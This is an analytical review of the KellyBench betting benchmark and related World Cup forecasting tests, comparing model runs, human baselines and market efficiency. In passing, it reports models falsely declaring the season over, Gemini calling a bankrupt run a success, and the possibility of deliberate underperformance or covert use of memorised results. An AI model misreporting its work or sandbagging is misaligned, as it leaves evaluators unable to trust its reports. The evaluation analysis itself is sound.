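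The static group should include the Opus run that made 21.5%, since Grady and colleagues say it never adapted during the season. If it does, only one set of returns fits the group's average of −70.0%: Opus's 21.5%, Gemini's −63.6%, Kimi's −77.7% and three ruined runs. The ruined runs are almost certainly Gemini's, because four of its five runs never retrained.

The case for retraining looks much weaker given which models the static runs came from. Four of the six came from Gemini and one from Kimi, the two models with the lowest average returns. If each of the six had earned its model's average, the group would still have lost 61%.

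Comparing runs of the same model removes that problem, but the results conflict. Gemini's only retrained run was its best, but Opus did best in its static run, and its other four runs lost 19.4% on average. Kimi's static run was also its best, though it still lost 77.7%.

Some of the link may also run in the opposite direction, because a run that goes broke in October has few chances to retrain, and a run that can no longer use its tools has none. Changes in staking also count as adaptation in these groups. One Opus run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses, and a GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets. Both changes would reduce losses for a bettor without an edge, even if the forecasts did not improve.

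Retraining alone also has a limited effect. The files hold more than 11,000 Premier League matches from before the season, and a full season adds 380, so retraining will hardly change a program that gives every match equal weight. Updating a team's recent form or Elo rating matters more, especially for a promoted team, and a program can do that without retraining.

Grady and colleagues could test the effect of daily retraining directly by putting the finished program from one run through the season twice, once with retraining and once without, under the same staking rule. This would cost little because no language model would have to run again.

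### How common each failure was

Grady and colleagues also counted how many of the 25 runs showed each of several failures. One run can appear in several rows.

| Failure | Runs affected |
|---|---|
| No general method for newly promoted teams | 22 |
| Draws or outsiders consistently misjudged | 22 |
| Betting tools used incorrectly at some point | 13 |
| No Kelly or other principled staking when betting | 9 |
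| Season declared over while still running | 8 |
| Kelly code written but never used | 7 |
| Program never retrained | 7 |
| Results leaked into the backtest or forecasts | 7 |

Almost every run had the two most common failures, so these explain the least about why some runs did better than others. They may still explain why nearly all the runs lost money. Comparing runs with and without each of the rarer failures would be useful, but Grady and colleagues publish only the totals.

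The three profitable runs also had serious flaws, such as data leakage in Opus's backtest, so avoiding mistakes does not seem to have set them apart.

Some categories are also broad. Incorrect use of the betting tools could cover anything from a mistyped command that the model fixed at once to Kimi's accidental bet of nearly its whole bankroll. The figure for retraining conflicts with the main text, which says that in most runs the model trained its programs once and never updated them. Perhaps the table uses a stricter definition.

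For promoted teams, the best attempts relied mostly on the bookmaker's odds. One GPT-5.4 program ignored the names of teams it had not seen before, so its forecasts for them depended largely on the odds. It also used the share of a team's last 20 matches played in the Championship, the division below the Premier League. Neither feature estimates how good a promoted team is, but a program that stays close to the odds on Luton will not calculate a false edge of 200%.

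Misjudging outsiders is especially expensive because bookmakers do not spread their margin evenly. Goto and colleagues found that bets on outsiders lose more per £1 than bets on favourites at all five bookmakers, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. They measured it with a power applied to the probabilities implied by the odds, where a power of 1 means no bias. The power was 1.08 for Bet365, KellyBench's first choice for odds.

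This correction lowers Burnley's chance against City from 11.8% to 10.6%. A £1 bet on Burnley at 8.0 would then lose 15p on average, while a £1 bet on City at 1.33 would lose only 2p. The average margin of about 5% therefore understates the cost of repeatedly backing outsiders, as several runs did.

### The sophistication score

Because profit depends so much on luck, Grady and colleagues also graded each run's strategy. They consulted people who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds, which bet using statistical models, and drew up a checklist of 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. A run's sophistication score is the percentage of these points it earns.

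Most of the checklist is secret, so that it stays useful for testing future models. The four published criteria are:

- **Staking.** No points for not using Kelly, one for full Kelly and two for fractional Kelly.
- **Team strength.** One point for an Elo rating or an average that favours recent matches, and two for a state-space model, which treats a team's strength as a hidden quantity that drifts over time.
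- **Promoted teams.** One point for any special approach.
- **False positives.** One point for allowing for the number of ideas tested, as someone should who picks the best of 20 betting rules.

| Model | Sophistication score | Average points out of 52 | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 13.8 | 564 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 11.6 | 848 |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | 9.0 | 753 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | 6.6 | 636 |
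| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 4.6 | 734 |

The scores are low partly because the models almost entirely ignored the detailed player statistics and used simpler team figures. Making more tool calls did not mean a better strategy. Opus had the highest score with the fewest calls.

The first release used a 44-point version of the checklist, on which Opus scored 14.3 points (32.6%). On the later version, it scored 13.8 points (26.5%). The percentage fell mostly because the later version has a higher maximum, so percentages from the two versions are not comparable.

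Grady and colleagues found a moderate, statistically significant correlation between score and return across runs. The correlation is stronger among the five model averages, at 0.88, but with only five points, one that strong would arise by chance about one time in 20. There are also obvious exceptions. Gemini has the lowest score but a better average return than Kimi, and the run that Grady and colleagues consider GPT-5.4's most sophisticated was its worst.

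The link with ruin looks stronger. About 8% of runs that scored between 11 and 18 points went broke, compared with about 55% of those that scored five or fewer. These percentages could represent as few as one run in 12 and five in nine. The low-scoring group also probably consists mostly of Gemini and Kimi runs, since those models have the lowest average scores, and they account for five of the six ruined runs in the main results. Anything else those two models do badly would therefore also appear linked to ruin.

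Another objection is that the checklist gives points for cautious staking, which prevents ruin almost by definition, however bad the forecasts. Part of the link is therefore built into the score. Grady and colleagues report that the score predicts ruin with a p-value below 0.001, but acknowledge that this probably reflects the staking criteria.

The same objection applies to return, but less strongly. Among runs without an edge, those that earn points for caution will tend to lose less, even if the rest of their strategy is worthless. But the published staking criterion gives points for Kelly staking, not for caution in general. GPT-5.4 mostly bet flat percentages, which would earn no points on that criterion, yet it never went broke.

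The checklist also overlaps with the other comparisons, since it includes promoted teams and how a strategy handles change over the season. Failure counts, adaptation and sophistication are therefore not three independent signs that better methods lead to better results. Giving Opus the checklist in advance comes closer to an experiment, because it changes the strategy but not the model. For the existing runs, Grady and colleagues could recalculate the scores without the staking criteria and see how much of their link with return and ruin remains.

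## Changed conditions and human comparisons

Comparing existing runs can't separate the effect of a good strategy from the effect of the model that wrote it. Grady and colleagues also reran the season with Opus under changed conditions, three times for each change. They gave Opus a library of research papers, replaced the software it worked in, and showed it the expert checklist. They also ran two people's strategies and a standard forecasting method through the same season to see whether the test could be beaten.

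### A library and different software

The library held a long research summary and more than 30 academic papers on football forecasting, expected goals, scoring rules and Kelly betting. Opus could not look any of this up in ordinary runs. It read the summary but not all the papers. The main change was that it used the Dixon–Coles model, a 1997 forecasting method, more often. Its mean final bankroll was lower than in the ordinary runs. Its sophistication score was 29.5%, the same as in the three ordinary runs used for comparison.

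Because Grady and colleagues regard Dixon–Coles as outdated, they suggest that models may have poor taste in research. That seems a little harsh, because they stocked the library with papers that experts consider seminal, and Dixon–Coles is one of the best known. Dixon–Coles itself lost 15.4% in KellyBench, within five points of Opus's average, so switching to it should not have changed much.

The second experiment tested whether the software around the model was limiting its performance. Grady and colleagues replaced the standard software, ReSum, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the mean final bankroll fell again. The two set-ups may not have differed much, because the standard one already copied the format of Claude Code's tools.

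It's also unclear whether this experiment changed only the software. Grady and colleagues describe a simple swap in the text, but they label the Claude Code runs "lit review" in the results chart, which implies that those runs also had the library. If so, the right comparison is with the library runs, and nobody has tested Claude Code without the library.

Three runs are too few to rule out a useful benefit from either the papers or the software, though the results count against a very large one. If the library raised Opus's average return by ten points, and returns varied as much as in the ordinary runs, three new runs would still average less than the five ordinary ones nearly 30% of the time. With a true improvement of 20 points, this would happen about 13% of the time.

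### Opus with the checklist

When given the checklist, Opus scored 55.0% for sophistication, or about 28.6 of the 52 points, compared with an average of 13.8 in its ordinary runs. Grady and colleagues report that current models score below 50% without the checklist, so the checklist almost certainly changed the strategies. A model that has seen the scoring criteria should score higher, so it is more surprising that Opus still missed almost half the points. Grady and colleagues note that it did not follow all the instructions.

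The mean return over the three checklist runs was −0.7%, 10.5 points better than Opus's ordinary average. This is weak evidence of an improvement, since two of the ten possible sets of three ordinary Opus runs have a better average. If the checklist runs varied as much as the ordinary ones, a rough 95% interval for the effect on return is −39 to +60 points. Reliably detecting a true effect of 10.5 points would take about 85 runs under each condition.

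The checklist gives points for cautious staking, so it may have made Opus more consistent, in which case fewer runs would be enough. But caution also makes the result harder to interpret, because either better forecasts or smaller bets could have produced the −0.7%. The number of bets and the log-loss gap would help distinguish these explanations, but Grady and colleagues publish neither for these runs.

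The KellyBench paper concludes only that a better prompt or a separate planning stage might improve performance. It also acknowledges that the checklist removes much of the original task, which was to work out a good strategy without being told one.

### Two people and a goals model

One of the two people had spent two years building football models. The other was an AI researcher with five years' experience in deep learning and none in sports betting. Each had a week to build a forecasting model. The table compares their results with those of the two leading AI models.

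| Strategy | Return | Bets | Sophistication score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with betting-model experience | +5.1% | 39 | 73.1% |
| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | 140 | not published |
| GPT-5.4, mean of five runs | −7.9% | 115 | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, mean of five runs | −11.2% | 202 | 26.5% |
| Dixon–Coles | −15.4% | 249 | not published |

A fourth comparison strategy always staked 5% of the bankroll on the favourite. Grady and colleagues show it in a chart but leave it out of their table of returns.

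The Dixon–Coles model gives every club an attack rating and a defence rating, and calculates how many goals each side should score:

expected home goals = exp(home advantage + home side's attack − away side's defence)

expected away goals = exp(away side's attack − home side's defence)

The Poisson formula then turns these two numbers into a probability for every score. Assuming the two sides' goals are independent works badly for low scores, so the model adjusts the chances of 0–0, 1–0, 0–1 and 1–1. It also gives recent matches more weight when estimating the ratings.

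The Dixon–Coles adjustment usually raises the predicted chance of a draw. If the home side is expected to score 1.5 goals and the away side 1.1, the unadjusted formula gives a 25.8% chance of a draw. Setting the adjustment parameter to −0.1 raises that to 28.2%. This was a bad season for such an adjustment, because only 21.6% of matches ended in draws. The 15.4% loss may therefore make Dixon–Coles look worse than it would in an average year.

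Grady and colleagues write in one passage that Dixon–Coles beat three of the five AI models, and in another that it beat all five. Their table supports the first claim. Dixon–Coles did better than GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi, but GPT-5.4 and Opus both lost less.

Strategies in the table that placed more bets also generally did worse. The one with the fewest bets did best, the one with the most did worst, and only GPT-5.4 and the AI researcher are out of order. This is roughly what we would expect if no strategy had an edge and each lost the bookmaker's margin in proportion to the amount it bet. For Dixon–Coles, the margin alone would explain the whole loss if its 249 bets averaged about 1.2% of the starting bankroll. The actual stakes are not public, so this is only a possible explanation.

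### How much 39 bets can show

The person with betting experience designed around 260 inputs for the forecasting model and kept fewer than ten. The rest failed strict tests on past seasons, and several had looked good for a few seasons before they stopped working. This process was much more careful than anything the AI models did. It also led to very few bets. The count of 39, like GPT-5.4's 115, is too low for a full season under the daily betting rule, so either it leaves out penny bets or the rule did not apply to people.

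The strategy's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those 39 bets. Its expected profit was therefore only about 0.3 times the standard deviation of a season's result, and it would take about 43 such seasons for the expected profit to be two standard errors above zero. These figures assume that the probabilities were right, and the optimizer's curse suggests that the real chance of a loss was higher.

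A bettor with no edge could also have made money. With 39 equal bets at odds of 1.90, each with a 50% chance of winning, about 37% of seasons would end in profit. Based on the strategy's own figures, the chance of a profit is 62%. If the strategy works as claimed, a profit is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely as it would be with no edge.

The same doubt can remain with far larger samples. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* reports a profit of 1.0% over 37,467 simulated bets, with a 95% interval from −3.8% to +5.9%. The bets were far from independent because they all came from 280 matches, but that is still many more matches than 39 bets can cover.

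### Are models systematically worse than people?

The returns don't support Grady and colleagues' conclusion that models are "systematically underperforming humans". Three of the 25 AI runs made more than the experienced person did, and at least four made more than the AI researcher. The AI figures are also averages over five attempts, while each person has only one result. People's results would presumably vary too, but two people are too few to measure by how much.

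Grady and colleagues also do not say whether the two people who attempted the task could use the internet, or what kept them from using their memories of the 2023–24 season. The AI models had explicit instructions about this.

KellyBench has a better argument about strategy than about returns. It accepts that a single season limits what can be concluded from returns, but the experienced person scored 73.1% for sophistication, compared with 26.5% for the best AI model. Luck in a match, such as a late goal, can't change that score. The large difference fits the accounts of the runs, in which models left known errors in their programs and ignored most of the player data.

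The experienced modeller's high score is unsurprising, because it is one person's result on a checklist written by people from the same profession. The AI researcher's score would be more informative, because it would show whether a capable newcomer given a week also does better than the models. The evidence so far supports the claim that one experienced modeller built a much better strategy than any of the five AI models. Whether that strategy makes more money is a separate question that depends on whether anyone can beat these odds.

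### Whether the odds are beatable

Grady and colleagues cite *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market* (Elaad, Reade and Singleton, 2020) as evidence that the Premier League betting market is efficient, meaning that its odds already reflect the available information. The study covered eight seasons of English football, including 3,039 Premier League matches, and found no significant bias in the odds towards home wins, draws, away wins, favourites or outsiders. A bettor who consistently backed any one of these should expect to lose the bookmaker's margin, which averaged 4.8% in the Premier League. The margin in KellyBench is slightly higher, at 5.3%.

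Team ratings don't seem to help either. *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) compared Elo ratings with odds across 11 European countries. The ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match results, and the odds explained 12.1%. Adding the ratings to the odds raised the 12.1% by only 0.03 percentage points.

This matters because Grady and colleagues' main answer to the missing data is Bill Benter's method of blending a forecast with the odds. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, tested this for Dixon–Coles on 19 seasons of Serie A, the top Italian division. Each blended probability was proportional to

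(probability from the odds)^(1−w) × (probability from Dixon–Coles)^w

The blend uses only the odds when w = 0 and only the Dixon–Coles model when w = 1. The best value of w was zero, both on the 2,280 matches used to choose it and on 2,660 later ones, so giving the model any weight made the forecasts worse.

Pitcan then fitted a similar model to shots on target, in case goals were too rare to measure a team's strength well. The shots model had a weight of 0.35 in a blend with the goals model, so it added some information. Its weight was again zero in a blend with the odds, because the bookmakers had already accounted for the information in both models.

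*Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market* (Dixon and Coles, 1997) fitted the Dixon–Coles model to English matches from 1992 to 1995 and reported a positive return against bookmakers' odds from 1995–96. Bookmakers may have improved since then, or the result may partly reflect that particular season. *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?* (Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues, 2024) found biases that looked profitable in individual seasons of real football odds, but they did not last. Its simulations showed that statistically significant biases are likely to appear in single seasons even when the market is fully efficient. The same caution applies to the +5.1% in KellyBench.

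A more recent success relied on comparing odds across bookmakers, which a KellyBench model can't do because it sees only one bookmaker's odds for each match. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* describes a strategy that treated the average odds of many bookmakers as the best forecast and looked for individual bookmakers whose odds differed from it. In practice the profits didn't last, because bookmakers restricted the winning accounts. Elaad and colleagues found that most bookmakers overlook some information in their competitors' odds, although it explained at most 0.1% of the variation in their errors.

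The lack of late line-up news may matter less than it seems, because the odds Whelan followed on 1,120 Premier League matches became only slightly more accurate in the last day or two before kick-off. Not having tracking data and set-piece records could be a bigger handicap, since a professional fund can use them all season.

The bookmaker's margin is probably the largest obstacle. The experienced person called it "very unforgiving". Grady and colleagues reply that the models typically lose more than 10%, so better odds would not have changed the conclusion. That argument holds for Kimi or Gemini but is weaker for the two leading models, because a bettor with no edge who stakes twice the starting bankroll in total should lose about 10% to the margin alone.

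Their strongest point is the player data, which the models hardly used. The tests by Elaad and colleagues, Whelan and Pitcan didn't use it either, so they can't rule out an edge there. The experienced person expected to find more edges in player statistics with more time, but thought public data would leave only small ones. A reliable profit at a 5.3% margin therefore looks unlikely, though nobody has shown it is impossible. Applying Pitcan's blending test to a forecast built from player data over several seasons would answer the question much better than another year of bets, without requiring a language model to play through a season.

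Grady and colleagues also argue that KellyBench can measure progress even if no model can make a profit. That is true of forecasts and strategies, which can improve a great deal without becoming profitable, but less true of returns. If the odds are unbeatable, the best expected return is roughly zero, which a model could get by betting pennies, and Opus with the checklist was already within a percentage point of that.

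## Newer models and live matches

The April results come from five models and one season that had ended almost two years earlier. General Reasoning has since run newer models on the same season, and other researchers have tested models on matches that had not yet been played.

### The June models

In June 2026, General Reasoning added results for four models, all of which lost money on average. GLM-5.2 lost the least, about 30% over five runs, compared with 51.6% for GLM-5 in April. Its result would have placed third in April, behind GPT-5.4 and Opus. Kimi K2.6 lost about 60%, compared with 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Two models from the French company Mistral lost 78% and 99%.

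GLM's gain of about 22 points could be due to luck. The five GLM-5 runs have a standard deviation of 33 points. If the GLM-5.2 runs varied as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 21 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. GLM-5's one ruined run also accounts for more than half of the gap, since its other four runs lost 39.5% on average.

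Kimi's gain looks more likely to be real. K2.6 averaged −60%, so at least one of its runs must have returned −60% or better, while the best K2.5 run returned −77.7%. But the K2.5 runs were close together partly because they were all near the floor of −100%, and a model that loses less has more room to vary. If K2.6 had five runs with as much spread as GLM-5's, its gain of about 30 points would be 1.9 standard errors, which suggests a real improvement but isn't conclusive with so few runs.

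Even a real gain by Kimi K2.6 could come from more reliable tool use rather than better forecasting. K2.5 lost much of its money through garbled commands and false announcements that the season was over, so avoiding those errors alone could have improved results a great deal. The log-loss gap on K2.6's bets would help distinguish the two explanations.

The Mistral models have no April predecessors. The weaker one lost 99% on average, leaving about £2 of the original £220, so it must have lost nearly everything in nearly every run.

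General Reasoning estimated that GLM-5.2 trails the most capable models of the time by six months or more. The gap may be narrower on KellyBench alone. GLM-5.2 finished about 22 points behind GPT-5.4 and ahead of GLM-5 by roughly the same margin, and General Reasoning had tested GLM-5 only about two months earlier.

The reply describes the scores fairly, but KellyBench measures this gap poorly. The 22-point difference has a standard error of about 19 points, so five runs of each model can't establish that GPT-5.4 is better, let alone by how many months. Returns also cluster near zero, where any model that bets very small amounts will finish, which leaves a much better model little room to score higher. GPT-5.4 was also no longer OpenAI's newest model by June. A six-month lead in general ability could produce a gap in betting returns too small for five runs to detect.

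### Remembered scores

All the models in the April paper had training data that ran past the end of the 2023–24 season, so they had probably seen the scores, the final table and perhaps the movements in the odds. Grady and colleagues say a model could benefit from remembering either the result of a particular match or something about the season as a whole. For example, a model that knew Leicester City had won the league in 2015–16 could have profited from backing them that season without recalling any scores.

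The first kind of memory appeared in a GPT-5.4 run. Before Burnley played Manchester City, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew City had won 3–0, and that this suggested betting on City and on three or more goals. But it then wrote that it had to base its decisions on a reliable model, and it followed its forecasting program.

Betting on that one memory would have been enough to produce the highest return in the comparison. A £220 bet on three or more goals, at odds of 1.67, would have paid £367, a 67% return on the first evening, while no run made more than 34.1% over the whole season.

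Grady and colleagues argue that memory did not drive the results. The run records suggest that the models followed the rule against betting on hunches. To use remembered scores while appearing to follow its program, a model would have had to keep adjusting the program to suit the next match, but most runs changed their methods too little. The models also lost money and used unsophisticated strategies. Grady and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model did badly on purpose, because companies train models to perform well, but do not rule it out.

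This is convincing for individual scores. Opus's first bets were on Burnley, a draw and a low-scoring match, and a model that remembered the scores would be unlikely to have chosen those three.

Knowledge about the whole season is harder to rule out. The 2023–24 season had unusually many goals and few draws. Football programs often raise the predicted chance of a draw to match the historical average, and a model that remembered the season could leave this adjustment out without its code looking unusual. The runs are evidence against this, since GLM-5 assumed that 25% of matches would be draws and 22 of the 25 runs misjudged draws or outsiders. But a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influenced its choices, and a slight preference for one sensible method over another would be undetectable.

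Any such help would normally raise returns, so it doesn't weaken the finding that the models lost money. It matters more for comparisons between models. A few memorized facts could easily account for the 3.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus, and newer models may have memorized more of the season than their predecessors did, which is another reason to be cautious about the June gains.

One easy check would be to ask each model, outside the test, for the scores of all 380 matches, and then see whether its bets did better on the matches it could recall. Grady and colleagues advise others who run KellyBench to read the records and disqualify models that ignore the rule. They plan a live version once models start to do well. If they wait until then, the first profitable model will have made its profit on a season it may remember, just when it matters most to know whether memory explains the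 profit.

### Betting on the 2026 World Cup

Models can't recall the results of matches that haven't been played, so upcoming matches can test their forecasting. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested four models on all 104 matches of the men's World Cup, between 11 June and 19 July. They call the test WC2026-Agents.

About 24 hours before each match, every model received the same instructions. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes, and either bet up to $100 in virtual money or declined to bet. After the match, it received the final score and wrote an assessment of its forecast.

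Ding and colleagues included the betting market as the fifth competitor, turning bookmakers' odds into probabilities by removing the margin. The margin averaged about 5%, close to the margin in KellyBench. The market placed no bets, but the models' bets were settled at the bookmakers' odds.

The table includes the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the three probabilities and the outcome, with the actual result counted as 1 and the other two as 0. Lower is better, and giving each result a probability of one third scores 0.667.

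| Competitor | Correct results | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return per $1 staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.471 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.473 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
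| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.469 | – | – | – | – |

No model had a better Brier score than the market. On log loss, which KellyBench uses, Grok (0.803) and Claude (0.806) were slightly better than the market (0.807), but differences this small are not meaningful over 104 matches. The models mostly reproduced the market's forecasts. All four models picked the same result in 92% of matches, and each model's probabilities for the first-named team had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the market's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

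Three of the four models made a profit, which no model in KellyBench did on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model listed under the same name in both tests, went broke in three of its five KellyBench seasons but finished $322 ahead in this test, staking $84 on average. Grok made the most money and bet on every match, although Grok 4.20 had failed to finish two of its three KellyBench seasons. Ding and colleagues identify Grok only by its Expert Mode, so it may have been a different version. It also didn't have to keep track of a season, because the researchers gave it one match at a time.

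Neither profit is good evidence of skill. A bettor who put $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, or 10.0% of the money staked. Grok's 10.3% is almost the same, as expected given that it bet against the favourite only five times. Betting on favourites worked well in this tournament. For example, favourites with a chance of about 62% according to the odds won 78% of the time.

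Claude, by contrast, mentioned the market in every forecast but bet against the favourite in 58% of its bets, and it lost 24% of the money it staked against favourites. This resembles the April runs in which programs wrongly rated outsiders as good value. But when favourites do unusually well in a tournament, betting on outsiders does badly even if the reasoning is sound.

The returns are also very uncertain. If all of a model's bets had been the same size and at the same odds, the standard error of its return would be about 8 percentage points for Grok and 14 for Claude. Neither return is clearly different from zero. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market lost money for all four models. But by their own figures, Grok made 33% on its five such bets, though five bets are too few to support a conclusion either way.

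They also describe Grok's staking as similar to Kelly staking, which seems to overstate the similarity. A Kelly stake depends on the edge, but Grok's stakes rose with its confidence in the result (a correlation of 0.85) and hardly at all with the edge it believed it had (0.13).

The models differed more in how they assessed their own mistakes than in their forecasts. Gemini called 86% of its wrong picks incorrect, while ChatGPT called only 36% of its own incorrect and another 55% "partially correct". Gemini's result is surprising because it had described its bankruptcy in a KellyBench run as a success, though here it was given the score and asked a direct question.

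### Forecasts without bets

*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) tested 13 systems, not including Grok, on the same tournament. Nine received squads, recent results, statistics, news and any available odds a day before each match, while the other four searched for their own information. All 13 predicted the result and score, along with details such as line-ups, goalscorers and cards, but placed no bets.

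The next table compares the systems most relevant to KellyBench with the bookmaker BetVictor, the prediction market Polymarket, and the most common picks in a group of football fans.

| Forecaster | Correct results | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, with search | 70.7% | 17.2% |
| Football fans | 69.7% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.4% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.3% | 12.9% |
| BetVictor | 68.3% | 16.3% |
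| GLM-5.1 | 68.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with search | 68.0% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.7% | 11.8% |
| Polymarket | 65.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search | 63.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.8% | 12.7% |

Kimi K2.6 picked as many winners as the bookmaker and slightly more than GPT-5.4, but it lost about 60% of its money in KellyBench. Picking the most likely result mostly means naming the favourite, which is easy when you can see the odds and doesn't require judging whether they are generous.

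Most of these differences are small. A score of 68% over about 100 matches has a standard error of 4.6 points, and Wang and colleagues note that the comparisons don't all cover exactly the same matches. Gemini's low scores fit its poor forecasts in KellyBench, but its accuracy also depended on the test. The same model got 65.4% right in WC2026-Agents and either 63.5% or 59.8% here.

Web search didn't clearly help. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini each predicted more results correctly with search, but their overall scores were lower on the matches that both the searching and non-searching versions had forecast. The two versions also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about whether live news would have helped the models in KellyBench.

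Adding more models doesn't make up for having only one tournament. All 13 systems predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by three or four goals, and the match ended 0–0. In eight matches, all four models in WC2026-Agents wrongly picked the favourite. At least three more tests used the same World Cup: *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which includes a condition without web access or tools, *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), and *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (2026). All five tests' results depend on the same surprise results, much as every KellyBench run depends on the same season.

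### Why the World Cup bets are not a second KellyBench

Each model in WC2026-Agents chose its own stakes, but the limit was $100 on every match, regardless of earlier results. A losing model therefore could not go broke, and a winning model could not use its profits to bet more. Kimi's accidental £251 bet, which ended a KellyBench run, would have lost at most $100 here and would not have reduced the amount available for the next match.

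The two tests also measure returns differently. KellyBench reports the change in a bankroll, while Gemini's +3.7% is its $322 profit as a share of the money it staked. The same profit would have been 32% of a $1,000 starting bankroll, or 3% of the $10,400 needed to bet the maximum on every match. Gemini's +3.7% therefore can't be compared directly with its −66% on KellyBench in April.

The World Cup models had an easier task in other ways. They had access to current news and odds, and did not have to write a forecasting program, maintain it for 120 matchdays or keep track of decisions from months earlier. Most of their bets settled at opening odds, the first prices a bookmaker offers, even when the market had since moved. A model that found news of an injury could therefore, in effect, bet at a price set before the news. KellyBench uses closing odds and withholds the line-ups.

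WC2026-Agents also gave each model only one attempt, so it doesn't measure how much results vary from run to run. Wang and colleagues warn that rankings from a World Cup may not carry over to domestic leagues, which differ in schedule, squad stability and the information available before a match.

A closer repeat of KellyBench would have models manage a bankroll through a live league season, with several runs of each model in parallel. That would remove the memory problem, but a Premier League season lasts nine months. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model from the April paper still in WC2026-Agents in June, so by the end of a live season most of the results would probably be for models that their makers had already replaced.
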